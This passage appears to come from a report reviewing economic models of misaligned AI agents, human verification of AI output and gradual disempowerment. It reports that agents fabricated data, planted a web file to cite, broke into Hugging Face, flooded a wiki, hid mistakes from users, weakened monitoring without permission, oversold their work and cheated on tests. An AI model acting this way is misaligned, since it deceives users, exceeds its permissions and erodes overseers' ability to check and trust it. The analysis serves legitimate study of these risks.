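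The effect of ψ, the weight on the proxy score, is also uneven. Up to ψ = 0.020, zero diversion is an equilibrium, because the agent loses more from lower profit than it gains from a higher score when it diverts the first unit. An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective and never act on it. But equilibria with heavy diversion also exist from about 0.0167 upwards, and above 0.0272 the high-diversion outcome is the only one. Raising ψ by 18% from the example's 0.023 would remove the good outcome.

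### Why owners may install too much AI

Instead of taking computing capacity as given, Pinter next lets owners choose how much to install, at a cost that rises with the amount. This version uses milder numbers, in which a common loss takes half of income. Owners install A = 1, and agents divert 34% of it. At A = 1, the benefit to society of a little more capacity is 0.141, in units of welfare, against a cost of 0.200. Welfare would be highest at about A = 0.86.

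Each owner mistakenly treats the wage and the risk of a common loss as fixed. When all owners expand together, wages rise and make useful work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected. The extra diversion also raises the chance of a common loss, which directly reduces people's income and weakens the agents' interest in profit. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, their choices would match what is best for society.

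This calculation measures the welfare of a single representative household that works, owns the firms and pays for the computers. Workers without shares would see the cut differently, because solving the same example at 0.86 lowers the expected wage by about 2.4%. The wage before the loss is about 3% lower, while the chance of the loss falls only from 6.6% to 5.7%. The gain from the cut comes from what households save on installation, and someone who lives on wages alone gets none of it unless the owners share it.

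Losses also affect later investment. In a multi-period version of the model, a 20% loss of income leaves households with less to save, and the stock of AI capacity shrinks by 20%. Useful work is scarcer, so agents divert 7.5% of their capacity instead of 10%, and the chance of another loss drops from 4.9% to 3.0%. But the wage is nearly 7% lower in the following period, and both diversion and risk rise again as saving rebuilds the stock.

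### More AI in one industry can restrain agents in another

The case for cutting capacity weakens once the economy makes more than one thing. Pinter imagines a final product that combines software with consumer devices, each made with the help of AI agents. If device makers install more capacity, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which makes useful work on software more profitable, so the software agents return some of their capacity to it.

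In the numerical example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents about 0.25%. Each extra unit of capacity in devices lowers total diversion by 0.02 units, while an extra unit in software raises it by 0.63. Society would gain from more AI in devices and less in software, so a small charge on AI capacity in software raises welfare, while the same charge on devices lowers it. A charge on both raises welfare slightly. If the charge is 10% of the average cost of installing another unit, the gain is equivalent to a 0.047% rise in consumption, and output and wages would each fall by just under 1%.

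The result holds up fairly well when Pinter changes how much weight the agents put on their scores. More AI in devices raises welfare in 25 of 27 combinations. Total diversion falls in only 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the extra production outweighs the extra danger. The result can fail if customers can easily replace software with devices (an elasticity of substitution above 3.5 in this example), because a shortage of software then no longer raises its price enough to restrain the agents. It can also fail if device agents take much longer to run out of ways to game their tests, because the added risk can then outweigh the added production. A government would need to know a good deal about each industry before setting separate charges, which Pinter says would require precise calibration.

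### Checking agents, and putting many under one controller

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. In the model, this reduces ψ. In one example, owners spend enough to cut the weight on the score by more than half, but the agents still divert 37% of the capacity.

Owners may buy too little checking, since everyone benefits from a lower risk, but they may also buy too much. When all firms check more, useful output grows and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. With no common loss, owners would spend slightly more on checking than is best for total welfare, although workers benefit from the higher wages. With a common loss, owners spend too little if the reduction in danger outweighs this wage effect.

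Pinter finds a clearer case for moving money from capacity to supervision. Firms buy slightly fewer computers and use the savings to supervise them better. If the risk stayed the same, useful output would hardly change, because better supervision makes up for the lost capacity. But diversion falls, the risk falls with it, and agents then do more useful work. Unlike cutting capacity alone, this also raises wages.

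A different problem arises if one AI provider directs the agents of many firms and is large enough to affect wages. Diversion lowers the demand for labour, and the provider takes into account that this reduces its clients' wage bills. With the risk held fixed and a labour exponent of 0.4, a single provider for the whole economy would behave as if the weight on the proxy score were two thirds higher. Firms gain the wage savings at workers' expense, and both lose from the lower output.

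The same controller would also have a reason to divert less, because it would take into account the danger that diversion poses to all its clients, which no small agent does. Either effect can be larger, depending on how quickly the danger rises with diversion. Breaking up a dominant AI provider could therefore make agents divert more or less.

### When AI takes over workers' tasks

In the main example, useful AI work makes every worker more valuable. Pinter also considers AI that takes tasks away from workers, using the kind of task model found in Korinek and Suh. Output becomes

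Y = Z(L ÷ ℓ)^ℓ · (a ÷ (1 − ℓ))^(1 − ℓ),

where Z is productivity and ℓ is now the share of tasks that still need people. Doubling both labour and useful AI work doubles output, a property economists call constant returns. Automation means a fall in ℓ. With the same computers and the same workforce, the results are:

| Share of tasks that need people (ℓ) | 65% | 60% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 11.4% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
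| Output | 100 | 103.2 | 105.4 |
| Wage | 100 | 95.3 | 89.2 |
| Probability of the common loss | 5.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The agents divert less as they take over more of the work, because their useful work now earns more. Workers' total income still falls from 65 to 58, while the owners' income rises from 35 to 47. The lower risk of a loss barely offsets the fall for workers, whose expected wage drops by about 10%. The labour share falls in this exercise even though the AI behaves better, but it stays at 40% in the main example, where the AI behaves catastrophically.

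Automation also weakens the price effect that limits diversion. Under constant returns, a firm's profit from one more unit of useful work does not depend on how much it already has, so the restraint comes entirely from the fall in wages when useful work declines. If agents halve their useful work, the value of the next unit rises by 57% when 65% of tasks need people, and by 46% when 55% do. If no task needed people, the value would not rise at all, and only the diminishing returns of the proxy score would limit diversion.

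The table cannot extend to that point because at ℓ = 0.5, with the same computers and workforce, some people would already have to do tasks that AI can do, and the formula would no longer apply. The fall in diversion also depends on the assumption that firms buy no more capacity when AI can do more. Pinter notes that extra capacity could offset the fall.

Constant returns also affect the decision to invest, because at given prices an agent then aims to divert a fixed amount, however much capacity it has. An owner who installs less than that amount gets no useful work, and in this model installing AI is profitable only if the agent will divert no more than half of it. Owners therefore won't install the worst agents, provided they can tell in advance how the agents will behave.

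### Parameter values from AI models

The three outcomes in the main example depend on extreme numbers. In it, diverting a tenth of all capacity would bring a 39% chance of losing almost everything. To find more realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) for three assessments each of an imagined British economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. The models estimated how much capacity the agents would divert, how likely a common loss would be if the agents diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

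Their central answers put diversion at 1% to 6.5% without common risk. They gave a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of a common loss at 10% diversion, and expected people to keep 80% to 90% of their income if one occurred. The model has one equilibrium for each set of these values, and the risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The expected wage is only 0.1% to 0.9% lower than it would be with no diversion.

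Low diversion is largely an input to this exercise, as Pinter says, so the result mostly repeats the AI models' answers. The economic model adds only that the feedback is weak at those values. The twelve answers came from four AI models, so they are far from independent, and the respondents are the same kind of system as the agents they were judging. They also disagreed on what to count, with some including the manipulation of tests inside a firm and others counting actions that affect shared systems.

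The less likely answers are much worse than the central estimate. The AI models also described 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. In the worse of the two, people keep 30% of their income after a loss, which makes the expected wage about 62% lower than with no diversion. Pinter also built a case with three equilibria. Its values all lie within the ranges one respondent gave, though no respondent proposed that combination. Nobody assigned probabilities to these cases. They show that the small central estimate depends on the danger being small, and the exercise was meant to find out whether it is.

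### Misconduct that laboratories disclosed in 2026

AI laboratories disclosed many cases of unauthorised behaviour by agents in 2026, and some look like diversion. In one OpenAI case, a user asked for earnings figures for a county in California. The model could not get them, so it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The request appeared to have been completed, but the answer was worthless to the user.

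Another user wanted a list of large lakes with a citation from the web. The agent worked out the right answer, then put its own file online to have something to cite. The user got a correct list and a false appearance that a web source supported it. In the model, every unit of capacity used for appearances is taken from production, but the lake case suggests that creating a false appearance can take very little capacity.

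The model includes a common loss because the harm has also reached outsiders. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, trying to solve a test question, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Pinter cites this as an example of diversion that imposes costs on other firms. Researchers later found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had seen some 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The harm in both cases was far smaller than the common loss in the survey of AI models, which had to destroy at least 5% of a country's output.

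Anthropic's incidents fit the economic model less well. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. The models treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic says that they had received their safety training but ran without the safeguards it puts on released products.

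These agents were doing the task they had been given, but in the wrong place. The model leaves out harm from mistaken instructions because it assumes that only diverted capacity can cause a common loss and that agents foresee prices and risks perfectly. An economy with no diversion could still suffer losses from such mistakes.

The disclosures are weak evidence of how common diversion is. OpenAI warned that its reports were neither evidence of frequency nor a full account of known cases, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's three incidents occurred in 6 of 141,006 test runs, but this covers only one kind of event, in conditions that customers never encounter. Data from ordinary use are a better guide. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without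 permission in 1.9% of sessions in its public dataset, about as often as they seriously oversold their work. These rates resemble the 1% to 6.5% that the AI models supplied, but they are shares of sessions, and the economic model needs a share of computing capacity. The two can differ because an agent can spend nearly all its effort on the real job and misdescribe the result in one sentence.

None of this evidence tests whether price discipline works, that is, whether agents divert fewer resources when useful work is worth more. Pinter suggests estimating how agents' choices respond to firms' reward rules and to market prices. There is some reason to doubt that prices have this effect. A coding agent learns its habits in training, usually at a different company from the one that uses it, and nothing in the disclosed cases suggests that it responds to engineers' wages.

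### What the model leaves out

In the model, the wage falls at once when firms want fewer workers, so everyone keeps a job. In the 2030 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, wages take years to adjust, and people lose work in the meantime. If wages adjusted that slowly in the model, diversion would cause unemployment, and cheaper labour would no longer help to restrain the agents.

The model treats all workers as identical, so it cannot show whether diversion hurts software engineers more than cooks, which Pinter lists as a question for later research. It also assumes that firms cannot produce anything without AI and cannot switch to a provider whose agents behave better. The need for AI matters in the high-diversion outcome, where owners keep giving capacity to agents that waste 87% of it. A firm that could produce with workers alone would probably do so, and demand for labour might then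 rise.

In the economic model, owners also know exactly what their agents want and how they will act. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which many instances of an AI model in training added instructions to their own working notes to hide mistakes from the user. Owners of agents like that could not plan for diversion as owners in the economic model do, and might discover it only after investing.

In the model, the agent's objective never changes, and the agent cannot use diverted capacity to gain money, influence or any other lasting advantage. The worst outcome is therefore a loss of output. Charles Jones, and separately Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, study larger dangers from new technology, but in their work the risk comes from how fast people choose to develop or adopt it, not from what an agent does with its owner's resources.

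In this model, verification uses up goods but employs no one, so unreliable AI cannot hold wages up by creating work for checkers. Christian Catalini and his co-authors, by contrast, make checking the scarce human job in their model.

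## When output goes unchecked: a model of human verification

An AI agent can draft a contract in a minute, but a lawyer may need an hour to tell whether it is sound, and a flaw may go unnoticed for years. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around this difference between the time needed to produce work and the time needed to check it. They expect AI to push the price of any task with measurable results down towards the cost of the computing it uses, while people's capacity to check the results stays scarce.

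This changes which workers are most at risk. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026) describes, for comparison, the older view that automation takes repetitive work first and that education protects a job. In the newer view, AI can take over a task once someone can measure the results and feed them back to the machine, however much training people need to do it.

### Two costs for every task

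Catalini and colleagues rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task two costs:

cost of automating task i = i ÷ K_C

cost of checking task i = w × t ÷ S

Here K_C is the effective scale of computing, w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience, and t is the time it takes for an error to show. A compiler reports a mistake in milliseconds, while a bad start-up investment may take ten years to show. The formula includes the whole wait, even if the review takes an hour, because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it in the meantime.

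Firms automate a task when automation costs less than the wage. They can afford to check the output when checking costs less than B, the most they are willing to spend on it. These two conditions sort tasks into four groups.

| | Firms can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than people | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| People are cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

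More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but doesn't make them easier to check. The danger is in the runaway risk zone, where firms save money by using agents and don't check the work.

The paper summarises the danger in a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people minus the share that firms can afford to check. This number can mislead. Suppose AI is cheaper for 50% of tasks and firms can afford to check 60%, but only 30% of tasks meet both conditions. The gap is then −10 percentage points, yet agents do 20% of all tasks unchecked. The paper acknowledges that the danger comes from the unchecked tasks, but still uses the gap in its equation for how alignment changes.

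### What unverified agents take out of the economy

Output in the model comes from capital, measurable work and unmeasured work, which includes steering and checking agents. People and agents both do measurable work, but the agents' part counts only as far as people can verify it. The rest may use up resources without producing anything people want. The amount it uses up is

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

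where L is the amount of agent work, s is the share people can verify, and τ is alignment, from 0 to 1. X_A vanishes if the agents are perfectly aligned or if people can verify everything. Capital then changes as follows:

change in capital = Y − C − X_A − δK_G,

where Y is output, C is human consumption, K_G is the capital stock and δ is the rate at which it wears out. Pinter's agents waste computing capacity inside their own firms, but here unverified agents use up part of the economy's output, which households could have consumed or invested.

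The paper gives no numbers for this equation, so the ones below are only illustrative. People do 36 units of measurable work, and output is 10 × √(36 + sL). Capital stays constant, and people consume whatever is left.

| | Start | More agents, checking keeps pace | More agents, checking falls behind | Twice as many agents again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work (L) | 80 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Share people can verify (s) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
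| Alignment (τ) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Output (Y) | 100 | 189 | 140 | 189 |
| Used up by unverified agents (X_A) | 3 | 16 | 60 | 120 |
| Wear on capital | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Human consumption (C) | 77 | 153 | 60 | 49 |

When checking falls behind, output rises by 40% and human consumption falls by 22%. If people kept consuming 77, the capital stock would shrink by 17 a year. Output is the same in the second and last columns, but people consume three times as much in the second, a difference GDP figures would not show.

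Alignment falls in the example because, in the model, agents drift away from what people intend as the measurability gap widens. Only human steering and checking pull them back. Alignment eventually settles at T ÷ (T + η × gap), where T is the fraction of their time people spend steering and checking, and η is the speed of the drift. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.1, alignment settles at 0.5 when people spend 10% of their time on this work and at 0.83 when they spend 50%. The paper gives no estimate of η, so the formula cannot be used to work out how much oversight a real economy needs.

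### When another agent does more harm than good

One more unit of agent work is worth having as long as

s × (value of a verified unit of work) > (1 − τ) × (1 − s).

The left side is what a further agent adds to output, and the right side is what it uses up. In the example, the two sides are 0.21 and 0.04 when checking keeps pace. When checking falls behind, they are 0.143 and 0.15, so each further agent leaves people with less. More agents would help only if alignment were above 0.76, and it is 0.75.

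Catalini and colleagues call the good side of this threshold symbiosis and the bad side parasitism. They expect an economy to become an "Augmented Economy" if it invests enough in checking, and otherwise to drift towards a "Hollow Economy" with high output but little human benefit. They also allow for a different moral view, in which AI systems are humanity's successors and X_A is their consumption. This scenario is close to one in which AI systems accumulate capital of their own.

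The fall in consumption depends on the strong assumption that correct work is worth nothing if nobody can verify it. A program that does what its owner wants will run just as well if no one has read the code. Suppose the aligned part of the unverified work in the example counted towards output, so that useful agent work was [s + τ(1 − s)] × L. Consumption would then be 83 at the start, rising to 114 when checking fell behind and to 128 with twice as many agents. The resources used up would be the same as before. Whether unchecked AI makes people poorer therefore depends on how often unchecked work is good enough to use, and the paper offers no evidence on that.

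### Wages, and who gains from checking

The paper takes wages as given, but it predicts that pay for measurable tasks falls towards the cost of computing and that pay for work that resists measurement rises with total output. The example shows both effects if competition sets pay and the weights in production are 0.5 for measurable work, 0.2 for unmeasured work and 0.3 for capital. When agent work grows to 400 and checking keeps pace, people's income from measurable work drops from 18 to 9.5 and from unmeasured work rises from 20 to 38. Workers' total income rises, while the labour share falls from 38% to 25%.

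Wages are the same in the last column, where people consume only 49, because output and verified work have not changed. The equation does not determine who bears the loss of 120. If the owners of capital and agents bore all of it, they would be left with about 1, and workers would lose nothing. Catalini and colleagues instead expect firms to keep the gains and leave much of the damage to customers, business partners and the public.

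Among workers, they expect the winners to be experienced specialists, such as doctors or engineers who approve and take responsibility for a machine's output. Average expertise loses value because AI can replace it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes a milder loss, arguing that workers in the middle can keep their jobs and still lose their wage premium, because the premium depends on their skill being scarce.

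Even the specialists may gain only for a while. Each time they correct an agent, they create data that can train later agents. The paper calls this the Codifier's Curse. An expert who refused to help would achieve little, since another with similar knowledge would do the work for the money.

### Training the next generation of checkers

People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over much of the routine work on which juniors used to learn. In the model,

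change in experience = T_m + T_sim − d × S,

where T_m is the time people spend on measurable work, T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Suppose it fades by 10% a year and people spend half their time on measurable work. Experience settles at 5. If AI cuts that work to a fifth of their time, experience declines towards 2, and every check becomes 2.5 times as expensive. Half of the decline takes about seven years, so firms that stopped training juniors would notice little at first. To keep experience at 5, people would need to spend 30% of their time on simulated practice.

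Another part of the paper undercuts this argument by assuming that the expert's wage rises faster than experience, to explain why some firms cannot afford good checkers. If the wage grows with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience costs twice as much per check, so a loss of experience makes checking cheaper. Training more experts would presumably lower their wages, but the model cannot show this because it takes wages as given.

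In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini advises juniors to use AI to build things, find out what is wrong with them and try again. This may not teach them what they need. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which deals with university mathematics, argues that the skill needed to oversee AI is the one that studying with AI is least likely to build. The economists also argue that simulated practice can bring people up to the edge of current knowledge but no further, because AI could already do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly.

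### Who pays when unchecked work fails

Whether a firm checks an AI agent's work depends on how much of the damage from errors it would have to pay for. Suppose a piece of work has a 5% chance of causing damage of 1,000, and a check costing 30 would prevent it. The expected damage is 50, so the check is worth making. A firm that would bear only a fifth of the damage expects to lose 10, so it skips the check. It would check if it had to bear more than 60%.

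In the paper, firms always check too little unless they bear the full cost of failure, because the knowledge they gain from checking also helps others. In Pinter's model, where checking raises wages, firms can also spend too much on it. The paper recommends that governments require liability insurance and standardized incident reports, so that insurers can price the risk. It expresses doubt that private insurers could cover the worst damage from near-human-level AI.

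They expect some firms to sell guaranteed results instead of software, with human experts approving the work and the firm paying if it fails. In February 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs began selling an insured AI agent after a certifier had tested it with simulated attacks. Only firms with enough capital can offer such guarantees, so a few large firms may come to dominate. Part of the gains from verification would then go to their owners, which would limit how much verification could protect the labour share.

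### How much checking AI work gets

The best data come from software, where programmers review one another's changes before merging them into a product. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Faros AI, a software analytics company, of activity logs from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes. Review time rose by 91%, the average change was 154% larger, and the number of bugs rose by 9%. The review figure may include time that changes spent waiting, so it does not measure labour directly. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from the rest in other ways.

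The extra load seems to make reviewers less careful. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that more and larger changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. One could produce five changes a day but felt held back by the work of getting them approved. But developers who answered the accompanying survey did not report a significant change in how many preventable quality problems authors left for reviewers.

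Outside software, many people hardly check at all. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured how long workers took to submit a job application after requesting an AI-written cover letter. Among workers whose writing skill was below the median before they had the tool, 68% took less than a minute on average, compared with 51% of the better writers. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried a system that summarises research literature, and 22 of them rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5. Both settings are low-stakes, and the second study recorded attitudes rather than what people did with the summaries.

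People's willingness to check also depends on how much effort it takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which changing the effort and benefits of checking changed how often people accepted wrong AI answers. Nearly all the book's evidence on oversight predates agents that work unsupervised for long periods. For those agents, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing the final output misses errors and that thorough testing costs more than most firms can afford.

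Better AI does not necessarily make checking cheaper. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency makes 1.5 times as many harmful approvals (3 × ½). Errors also become a smaller share of decisions, and inspectors tend to miss rare errors. The paper cites Bastani and Cachon, who find that firms must pay supervisors more to stay alert as AI becomes more accurate.

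Evidence on hiring is much weaker. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% fall in the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces workers, while employment held steady or grew where it assists them. This fits the argument about lost training but does not show whether firms are hiring people to check AI. Part of the problem is missing data. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that there are no comparable worldwide figures on how often people override AI or on what its errors cost firms.

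### Can AI check AI?

If AI can check AI output reliably, human checking is not the scarce input that the model assumes. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checking would be cheap, but they argue that a checker built like the agent it checks will share its blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's and it misses one error in ten, wrong answers get through in 1% of cases. If it shares the agent's blind spots and misses half the errors, they get through in 5% of cases, and the firm may believe the figure is 1%. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini regards the result as a false sense of confidence.

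Over-trust can produce the same effect without shared blind spots. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewers appear to have been AI models. Some were told that the drafts they were checking had a 3% error rate when the real rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client.

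There is also evidence that AI checkers work. An adversarial AI checker in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) caught three false claims that a first pass had presented as theorems, though this is a single worked example and gives no general success rate. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for possible errors and another judges whether each is real. The split helps because errors are easier to confirm than to find. Catalini and colleagues mention a case in which coding models learned to cheat on their tests and a second model caught them by reading their reasoning. They advise firms to check with different kinds of models and to keep the checker independent of the agent, so they accept that AI can do part of the checking.

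The model also makes human checking scarce partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes a test, in the model it counts as ordinary measurable work that agents can do. People are left with whatever machines cannot yet check, and the model does not show how much that will be.

Adding an AI checker may not reduce the human workload either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared software projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer with projects that had not. Maintainers of the adopting projects ended up with more work overall. Human contributors submitted many more changes in the first month, and submissions from bots kept rising after that.

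### Could checking employ many people?

If a task takes a person ten hours and checking an agent's version takes one, firms would have to sell ten times as much to employ as many people as before. That is far more than the 98% increase in merged changes that Faros AI found. Demand may grow that much in some industries as work gets cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues do not expect checking to employ large numbers of people. They think firms will check samples and automate the rest, with a few highly paid experts each overseeing many agents.

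Catalini told Farsight that far fewer people would be needed to do the work of a whole team. He expects new occupations to appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation, and lists retraining as the top priority for governments. He dismisses the idea that taste or judgment will protect most jobs, because AI keeps making more kinds of work measurable. He makes exceptions for frontier research, for politics and other work that depends on agreement between people, and for those who decide what is worth doing. These predictions don't include an estimate of how many jobs there will be.

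### Does competition punish firms that skip checking?

Checking AI output can give a firm a competitive advantage if customers can tell checked work from unchecked work before they buy. Where they cannot, firms that skip checking can use their lower costs to undercut careful firms and take their business. The damage from unchecked work may not appear for years, and by then the careful firms may have closed. Catalini and colleagues predict this outcome where liability is weak, yet they also advise firms to treat checking as a lasting competitive advantage. Both can be true, because regulators and courts protect customers in medicine and finance but mostly do not protect buyers of cheap online content.

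Catalini's policy recommendations are in tension. He told Murray that limits meant to keep AI in a supporting role are unlikely to survive competitive pressure, and that governments should shape firms' incentives instead. The paper's proposals include compulsory insurance and barriers against uncertified AI services from abroad. In the interview with Farsight, he argued that AI changes too fast for detailed regulation, and that making verification easier to build and fund would achieve more than safety mandates written in advance. Cheaper checking would help a firm that already wants to check, but in the example of the 1,000 in damage, a firm that bears only a fifth of the loss would still skip any check that cost more than 10.

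## When a falling labour share weakens human control: gradual disempowerment

Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms pay for the damage that unchecked AI does. That will work only if governments keep acting for the people harmed, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to doubt that they will. They argue that markets, cultures and governments serve people partly because they cannot run without human work, and that AI could end this dependence. In Pinter's model, wages fall because agents misbehave, but in their scenario people lose their wages and then their control over society even if every AI system does its job.

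*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of getting it back. Relying on AI does not by itself meet this definition.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six premises:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
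2. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. The more of that work and thought AI supplies, the less people can steer in either way.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively and do more harm.
5. When one system drifts away from human interests, it pulls the others with it.
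6. If several systems drift together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually to keep themselves alive.

The economy is the clearest example of how people influence society without trying to. Household spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of that income, and firms would have less reason to make what they want. Strikes would lose their force, and industries that many people refuse to work in could use AI instead.

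Kulveit and colleagues call the labour share remarkably stable over more than a century. It has fallen in the United States since the late 1980s, but household spending still makes up most of the economy there. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore depends on a much larger fall than any so far.

Governments depend on people for taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a fraction of GDP:

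maximum labour tax revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP at a labour share of 60%. It falls to 37% at a labour share of 45%, roughly the level in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, and to under 10% at a labour share of 10%. With a labour share that low, a government would have to rely mainly on other taxes, and would lose much of its financial interest in whether its citizens were educated, healthy and employed.

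Governments also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and even dictators have to worry about revolt. AI could replace many of these workers and help a government spot and stop unrest before it spreads.

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep it going without human followers. The researchers' example of an idea that machines pass on easily is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and other cases may be no worse, but the character spread mainly for reasons other than its usefulness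 to people.

### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The numbers below are illustrative. In both later columns, the economy has grown tenfold and people's income has more than doubled.

| | Start | Relative | Absolute |
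|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income that people receive and spend | 90 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of income that people direct | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of food, energy and housing | 30 | 90 | 300 |
| Left over for everything else | 60 | 110 | nothing |

The outcomes differ because of the price of necessities. AI businesses also need land, energy and raw materials, and if they bid up the prices far enough, people can no longer afford to live on an income that once made them rich. Firms might also stop making goods for human customers, who account for a shrinking share of spending, though entertainment could stay cheap.

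Relative disempowerment can look like success. Elections could continue, crime could fall and public services could improve, while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters cannot understand those laws. Indigenous peoples in North America offer a cultural comparison. Modern tools have helped many of their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

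The table doesn't show who receives the other 800. If human shareholders received it and decided how to spend it, people as a whole would have lost nothing, although most individuals might have lost something. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and that others will spend and invest on people's behalf too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

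### Why no AI has to seek power

In gradual disempowerment, ordinary incentives are enough for humans to lose control to AI, whereas most accounts of losing control involve a system that plots to seize it. Suppose a firm replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have. The government loses income tax and makes up the difference by taxing AI companies. Those companies use their growing profits to lobby against limits on AI, and the government is reluctant to impose limits that would shrink its own revenue or help a rival country. Every AI system in this example does the task its owner set, so each has what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, and the harm falls on third parties.

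Some remedies can make matters worse. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state controls what AI may publish to protect human culture, officials gain power over what citizens read. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one system to another. They propose limits on AI ownership of assets, compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading a rule when it costs them more income. Countries that adopt the rules may also fall behind those that don't.

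The paper gives no probability for any of this. It quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal judgement and isn't based on a model.

### What oil states can tell us

No country has stopped needing workers, so the nearest existing case is a state funded by oil. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the theory of such "rentier states" to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy observed that a government with large payments from abroad can expand without taxing its citizens, which leaves it free to buy off pressure groups and repress opponents. Later writers summed up the theory by reversing an old slogan to "no representation without taxation".

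Many statistical studies support the theory. Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that greater reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Silje Aslaksen separated changes within countries from differences between them, and estimated that a 10% increase in oil extraction as a share of GDP is associated with a long-run loss of about half a point on a seven-point scale of political rights. In US states, Ellis Goldberg and colleagues linked oil and coal income to lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor.

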